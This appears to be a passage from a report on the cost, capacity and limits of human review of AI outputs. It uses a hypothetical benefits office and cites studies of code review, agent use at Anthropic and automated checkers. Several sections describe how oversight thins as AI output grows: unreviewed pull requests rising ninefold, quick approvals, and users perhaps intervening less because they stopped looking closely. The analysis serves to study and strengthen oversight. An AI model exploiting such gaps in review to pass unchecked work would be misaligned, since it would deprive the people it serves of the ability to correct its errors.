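Staff used to learn on easy cases, which are now the first that AI systems take over. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its AI model Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about a "paradox of supervision": checking Claude's code requires coding skills that they practise less because Claude writes the code. One senior engineer said junior colleagues came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. Another said a beginner would need deliberate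 effort to keep improving. Others expected never to need the old skills again, and some occasionally wrote code by hand to maintain theirs.

These opinions come from employees of the company that sells the tool, who gave their names and may have volunteered because they had strong views. They are evidence that experts see the problem, but they don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

Colonoscopy studies of beginners have produced conflicting results. In Norway, less experienced doctors did better with AI but kept no significant gain after it was removed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. That study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching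 could explain the result.

The 50 randomly sampled decisions that clerks at the benefits office read each day already give them some of the practice they need. Clerks decide these claims before they see the system's answer, and most are ordinary claims that the system would otherwise decide alone. Split among the eight clerks on duty, the sample gives each clerk about half an hour a day of practice without AI, and the staffing plan already includes that time.

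New clerks could start on the same claims. If a beginner needed 500 ordinary cases before moving on to the referred ones, a daily sample of 50 would train five beginners in ten weeks, but experienced clerks would get no practice from the sample during that time. The office also uses the sample to measure how often the system is wrong, and beginners will miss errors. An experienced clerk would have to recheck some of their claims, or the missed errors would make the system appear to have improved.

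## What human review costs and how far it can grow

The benefits office also pays for the time clerks spend away from the queue on training, breaks and test claims. Its staffing plan keeps eight people on duty so that five are reviewing at any moment. If each person on duty costs 50 dollars an hour, including leave and overheads, the team costs 400 dollars an hour. It reviews 40 claims an hour, so each review costs 10 dollars.

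The five minutes that a clerk spends on the claim account for only 4.17 dollars of this. The rest pays for breaks and for the slack that keeps reviewers under the 70% ceiling, so a manager who budgets 4.17 dollars leaves no room for either. Adding the daily sample and the monthly test raises the number on duty to nine and the cost to 11.25 dollars per referred claim, excluding software, supervision and appeals.

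When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight, where appropriate, would cost users of a high-risk system about 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year in staff time. At 50 euros an hour, that buys two to three hours a week. The benefits office, open for 2,000 hours a year with eight people on duty, needs 16,000 hours of staff time, or 800,000 dollars. The Commission's figure may suit a firm that uses AI to rank job applicants a few times a year, but it is far too low for an office that reviews claims all day.

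### When a review pays for itself

A review pays for itself when the damage it prevents is worth more than the review costs. If $p$ is the chance that an output is wrong, $d$ the detection rate, $D$ the average damage from an error and $c$ the cost of a review, the condition is

$$p\times d\times D>c$$

Suppose a review costs 10 dollars, 2% of outputs are wrong, and each error does 1,000 dollars of damage. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors prevent an average of 16 dollars of damage per review, a net gain of 6 dollars. Reviewers who catch 20% prevent only 4 dollars, a net loss of 6 dollars. The break-even detection rate is 10/(0.02 × 1,000), or 50%.

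At the same damage per error, the benefits office's own cases give very different results.

| Cases | Chance of error | Detection rate | Damage prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred claims | 20% | 75% | 150 dollars |
| Refusals that nobody reads now | 3% | 50% | 15 dollars |
| All decisions that nobody reads now | 1% | 50% | 5 dollars |

Averages can make review look more valuable than it is. Suppose 1.9% of outputs contain an error that costs 100 dollars and 0.1% contain one that costs 18,100 dollars. The overall error rate is 2% and the average damage per error is 1,000 dollars. If clerks catch 80% of the cheap errors but 20% of the expensive ones, their overall detection rate is 77%. Multiplying these three figures gives an expected saving of 15.40 dollars per review. The actual saving is 5.14 dollars, because clerks miss most of the expensive errors, which cause most of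 the damage. An office should therefore calculate the savings separately for each kind of error.

Reviewers also reject correct outputs, which costs money. If they wrongly reject a share $f$ of the correct outputs and each mistake costs $F$ to put right, the condition becomes

$$p\,d\,D-(1-p)\,f\,F>c$$

When 2% of claims contain errors and clerks catch 80% of them, review brings a benefit of 16 dollars per claim if clerks hold up no correct claims. If each wrongful hold costs 100 dollars, holding up 5% of the correct claims reduces the benefit to 11.10 dollars. Holding up 10% reduces it to 6.20 dollars, which is less than the review costs.

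A more accurate system weakens the financial case for review. If 0.5% of outputs were wrong, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 5 dollars of damage per case. Good review may also cost more. Bastani and Cachon, whom Naito cites, found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant increases as AI becomes more accurate. Total harm can still grow even as accuracy improves. Naito imagines an agency that halves its error rate but, because of AI, has three times as many applications to review, and so approves 50% more harmful ones.

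### Legal duties and rights

The office pays for review, but the claimant suffers most of the damage from a mistake. A wrong refusal saves the office money until someone appeals. An office that counted only its own losses would conclude that reviewing refusals is never worth the money. The damage figure has to include what claimants lose, and some of those losses, such as an eviction, have no obvious price.

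Legal duties hold even when a complete calculation of costs and benefits weighs against review. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the office must assign competent people to oversight whether or not each review saves the 10 dollars it costs. Two people must confirm a biometric match even if the second rarely finds anything. The rule also relies on averages, although rights belong to individuals. Under it, the office would accept a household's loss of income if preventing such losses cost slightly more than the price it had put on them.

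The calculation is defensible for choices that the law leaves open, such as how many refusals to sample or when to bring in a second reviewer. The office has to divide a limited number of hours anyway, and dividing them without figures is no fairer. The AI Act also ties oversight to the system's risks. But the calculation doesn't justify dropping a review that the law requires. If an office spends 10 dollars on such a review to prevent 4 dollars of damage, it should improve its detection rate instead.

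### Volume, time and capacity

Money can't buy review if there aren't enough reviewers. For every output to get a proper review, the volume $V$ multiplied by the time per case $L$ must be no more than the review capacity $C$:

$$V\times L\le C$$

The office's 40 referred claims take 200 minutes an hour, and its five reviewers have 210 under the 70% ceiling.

Naito divides the time per case into three parts. Triage means working out what kind of statement the output makes, such as a fact, an inference or a calculation, and therefore how to check it. Judgment means checking it. Response is what follows, such as writing a reasoned rejection. A more accurate system may shorten judgment, partly because people check less when errors are rare. It doesn't shorten response, which grows with the number of outputs an institution accepts and has to act on.

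Naito's main result concerns growth. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage every year while an organisation adds a fixed number of reviewers, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. With a yearly growth rate $g$, a starting capacity $s$ times the starting workload, and yearly additions equal to a share $a$ of the starting capacity, this happens at the time $t$ when

$$(1+g)^t=s(1+at)$$

At 30% growth and with no hiring, the benefits office would use up its spare ten minutes in about ten weeks. If it doubled the team to ten reviewers and then added two every year, it would run out of capacity in the sixth year. By Naito's calculation, doubling capacity once delays the shortfall by 2.6 years at that growth rate, and a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left for an office that isn't hiring.

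The result depends on whether the workload grows that way. Naito limits the argument to places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices and academic journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Benefit claims are limited by the number of people in an area who can apply. The office might handle 2,000 claims an hour after taking over other regions, but its workload wouldn't keep growing by 30% a year.

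### The ceiling on speed-up

However fast an AI system becomes, the part of the work that people still do limits the overall gain. If people keep a share $h$ of the original work and AI does the rest $k$ times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/h$. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that people keep | Speed-up if AI does the rest ten times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
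|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If the benefits office's clerks used to spend five minutes on every claim, 200 claims took them 1,000 minutes. They now spend 200 minutes on the 40 referred claims, a fifth of the time. Each clerk can therefore handle at most five times as many claims as before, even if the software takes no time. To go beyond that, the office would have to refer a smaller share of claims or review them faster, and either could let more errors through.

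The human share also tends to be the hardest work. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it. Failures add to the human share because somebody has to find and correct them. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company halved its AI productivity forecast after analysing how often Claude fails in real use.

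### A software company that doubled its output

Software development already shows what can happen when AI output grows faster than review. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague usually checks before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within 12 months.

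| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

AI accounts for only part of the doubling. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also paid for AI tools with no per-user limit, and the researchers regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

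Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If the percentages in the table start from the same baseline as the volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

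As this company's output grew, it kept the review workload within capacity only by letting review become less thorough. Many changes got a quick approval, and about a third got no human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, but these measures are coarse and miss hidden defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, which an automated reviewer doesn't do.

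The company's spending on Anthropic's agent Claude Code rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or roughly 19 dollars per pull request. If an engineer costs 100 dollars an hour, that would pay a colleague to read each change for about 11 minutes.

Other data suggest that review can offset part of the gain from AI. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring development teams, compared teams in a group of more than 10,000 developers. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 500,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, they estimate that AI tools raised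 the number of code changes by 240%, projects by 80% and released versions by 30%. The shrinking gains are consistent with a bottleneck between writing code and releasing it, which could be review or deciding what is worth releasing. Neither study was a randomised experiment.

### Agents that wait for people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by Anthropic's institute in October 2026, draws on company records, staff surveys and 17 interviews. According to Financial Express, about 80% of the time in interactive Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. A faster agent could therefore shorten such a session by at most about a fifth. Anthropic attributes the waiting to a shortage of human attention.

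Review accounts for only part of the waiting. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* lists instructions, decisions, feedback and approvals among the things agents wait for. A waiting agent also costs little, and a person who runs several at once will keep some of them waiting. The 80% therefore doesn't show that employees had no time left. The amount of text agents produce is a better sign of overload. The report estimates that reading all the output of interactive sessions would take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week. Someone reading for 40 hours could get through less than a tenth of it.

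The share of employees' interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", meaning work on systems that manage, monitor and coordinate agents, also rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This is a share of sessions, not of the working day, but it suggests that part of the time AI saves goes into running the AI, which raises the human share in the speed-up formula.

The report also shows that junior employees' share of Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% at the start of 2025 to 9% in the latest figures. Because Anthropic had tripled in size within a year, NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes this as a falling share, not a hiring freeze. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. If other employers do the same, fewer people will get the experience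 they need to become expert reviewers, and the capacity to check AI could shrink as AI output grows.

Anthropic reported all of this about itself while selling the product and preparing to go public. Two of the four authors are Anthropic economists. Diario TI points out that the figures don't prove AI caused the change in hiring, and the authors warn that the company is not typical. The much-quoted comparison that agents work six times as many hours as their users is especially weak. It assumes a 40-hour week for each person and adds up the running time of every agent, including helper agents started by other agents, so it doesn't compare equal amounts of work.

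### Hiring reviewers and giving them better tools

The most direct answer is to hire more staff, and this works for the benefits office. If the office handled 2,000 claims an hour and referred 400, it would need 48 people reviewing at any moment, 72 on duty and 90 on the payroll. The 72 on duty would cost $3,600 an hour, or $9 per review. Since reviewing a referred claim prevents about $150 of damage, the office can justify that expense at any size. Hiring also means that a person still judges every difficult case.

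Better tools let the same staff do more work. The assistant in the Los Angeles court experiment cut the time for each legal requirement by 25.9%. If the benefits office achieved the same saving on a whole claim, its capacity would rise by 35%. A workload growing at 30% a year would absorb that increase in about 14 months.

This answer assumes that employers can find reviewers as fast as the workload grows. The software company that He and colleagues studied did not find them that fast, although many of its engineers were qualified to review. Hiring is even harder when expertise is scarce. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that computer-science conferences can recruit more reviewers by paying them or by obliging authors to review, but can't create experts on demand.

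Hiring more reviewers is also worthwhile only if it improves decisions. Wang and colleagues doubt that it does for scientific papers, because nobody can establish at the time of review whether a paper is important. Without a right answer to check against, a conference can't tell whether training has improved its reviewers, and adding reviewers may only add opinions. The law and the records settle most benefits claims, so the benefits office can test new clerks on planted errors and check whether a larger team still catches 75% of them.

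The time per case may also change. At the software company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. If that doubled the reading time, the company would need twice as many reviewers even if the number of pull requests stopped rising.

### Letting automated checks handle routine cases

An automated check costs little per case and doesn't get tired, so an organisation can run it on everything, including the 160 claims an hour that no clerk reads. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, a classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, AI cut radiologists' readings by almost half without a loss of sensitivity. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action slows work without necessarily making it safer, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere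 else*.

Suppose the 400 claims referred each hour next year first go through an automated check. Eighty of the system's proposals are wrong. The check flags 90% of these and 10% of the correct proposals, so clerks receive 72 wrong proposals and 32 correct ones. Handling these 104 claims takes 13 reviewers, which requires 20 people on duty and costs 1,000 dollars an hour instead of 3,600.

Whether the office comes out ahead depends on how many errors the clerks catch. At a 75% detection rate they miss 18, and the check has already missed eight, so 26 wrong decisions an hour take effect, compared with 20 if clerks had read all 400 proposals. At 1,000 dollars per error, the six extra errors cost 6,000 dollars, while the office saves 2,600 dollars. However, about seven in ten of the flagged proposals are wrong, and people find faults more reliably when faults are common. If the clerks' detection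 rate rose to 85%, about 19 errors would get through, slightly fewer than under full human review. The office can find out which detection rate to expect by planting errors before it reduces its staff.

Naito objects that somebody must check the AI verifier. A person who approves a case because an unchecked AI has passed it is certifying something that nobody reviewed. The objection is strong where no one can establish the right answer. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about AI reviewers of scientific papers, which learn from past human judgements of uncertain quality.

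It is weaker for benefit claims, because the office can measure the check on a random sample. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 careful checks that find no fault, whether the office has 160 unread claims an hour or 1,600. The work of testing the check therefore doesn't have to grow with volume. But sampling doesn't correct errors in the claims outside the sample. If 1% of unread decisions were wrong at either volume, the number of people harmed would still rise from 1.6 to 16 an hour.

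Automated checks can also create new work for people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers who use AI in code review, found that 89% verify whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. If a check produces many doubtful comments, verifying them could take up much of the time it was supposed to save.

Finally, someone has to decide which cases are routine. The woman with a stranger's salary on her file had a simple claim that got a confident, wrong answer. An automated check that read the same file would probably pass that answer, while one that compared dates of birth with an independent register would not. Anthropic reported that average human interventions per session in its internal use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Users may have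 intervened less because the agent needed less help or because they had stopped looking closely, so the drop doesn't prove that the remaining cases are safe.

### Limiting output to what people can review

An organisation can also keep the workload within capacity by producing or accepting less. Of the three answers, only this one guarantees enough time for each review, however fast the AI becomes.

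Naito worked out a version for institutions that receive submissions from the public, called Flow-by-Flow. It has three parts. The institution first estimates how much work each submission will cause by counting features such as pages, claims and references, without judging the content. Each count is divided by the median for past submissions in the field to give $x_i$, and the score is

$$S=\prod_i \max(1,x_i)^{w_i}$$

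where $w_i$ is the weight of each feature. An application at or below the median on every feature scores 1. With all weights equal to 1, an application with twice the usual pages, claims and references scores 8.

The institution then caps the time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. A review counts as finished only when it has reached the required depth, and the rest waits until the next week. People must spend extra time to submit something with a high score, or to submit anything after using up their allowance. In Naito's illustration, they wait at an office that checks their identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the limit, so a score eight times the limit means 16 hours. The aim is to make each additional bulky submission take up the submitter's time, even though AI can write it for almost nothing.

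Naito describes the waiting rule only to show that such a mechanism is possible and doesn't recommend it. The rule would burden disabled people and those who live far from an office, while a wealthy applicant could pay others to wait. The cap protects reviewers' time but doesn't shorten the queue. If submissions keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, the delay grows without limit.

The evidence for the design is a simulation with assumed values. The full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. If applicants learned to game the score within about six years, however, it outlasted extra capacity in fewer than half of the simulated cases. Even with the full design, half of the demand exceeded capacity after ten years in the median case. The most robust part was a plain limit on the number of submissions. In 2026, the preprint server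 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The European Patent Office charges for extra claims, and applicants filed fewer claims after it raised those fees in 2008. However, the US patent office adopted a cap on claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

The benefits office can't rely mainly on capping claims. Five reviewers can handle 42 referred claims an hour, so at a 20% referral rate the office can process 210 claims an hour in all. If 2,000 arrived each hour, 1,790 households an hour would join a queue. They have a right to a decision within a reasonable time, and many need the money this month.

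A cap works better when the output is optional. Robodebt's managers could have limited debt notices to the number their staff had time to verify. The government would have collected less money, but no one would have been denied something they were entitled to. Most AI agents in companies also do optional work. The company controls them directly, so it can enforce a cap by pausing them when the review queue is full, without identity checks or waiting rooms.

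An optional output with benefit $B$ is worth $B-pD$ on average if released without review and $B-p(1-d)D-c$ if reviewed. If the error rate $p$ is 2%, the damage per error $D$ is 1,000 dollars, the detection rate $d$ is 80% and the cost of review $c$ is 10 dollars, the output is worth $B-20$ dollars unreviewed and $B-14$ dollars reviewed. The company should then produce and review outputs whose benefit exceeds 14 dollars, and not produce the rest. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, a reviewed output is worth $B-26$ dollars, so the company should skip review and produce only outputs whose benefit exceeds 20 dollars.

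In practice, managers rarely know $B$. The company that He and colleagues studied counted pull requests, and none of their checks could show how much the added code accomplished. A cap makes managers consider what each output is worth, because they have to decide which ones get the 42 places an hour in the review queue. It will also prevent some harmless output, and a company that adopts a cap when its competitors don't may lose customers to them.
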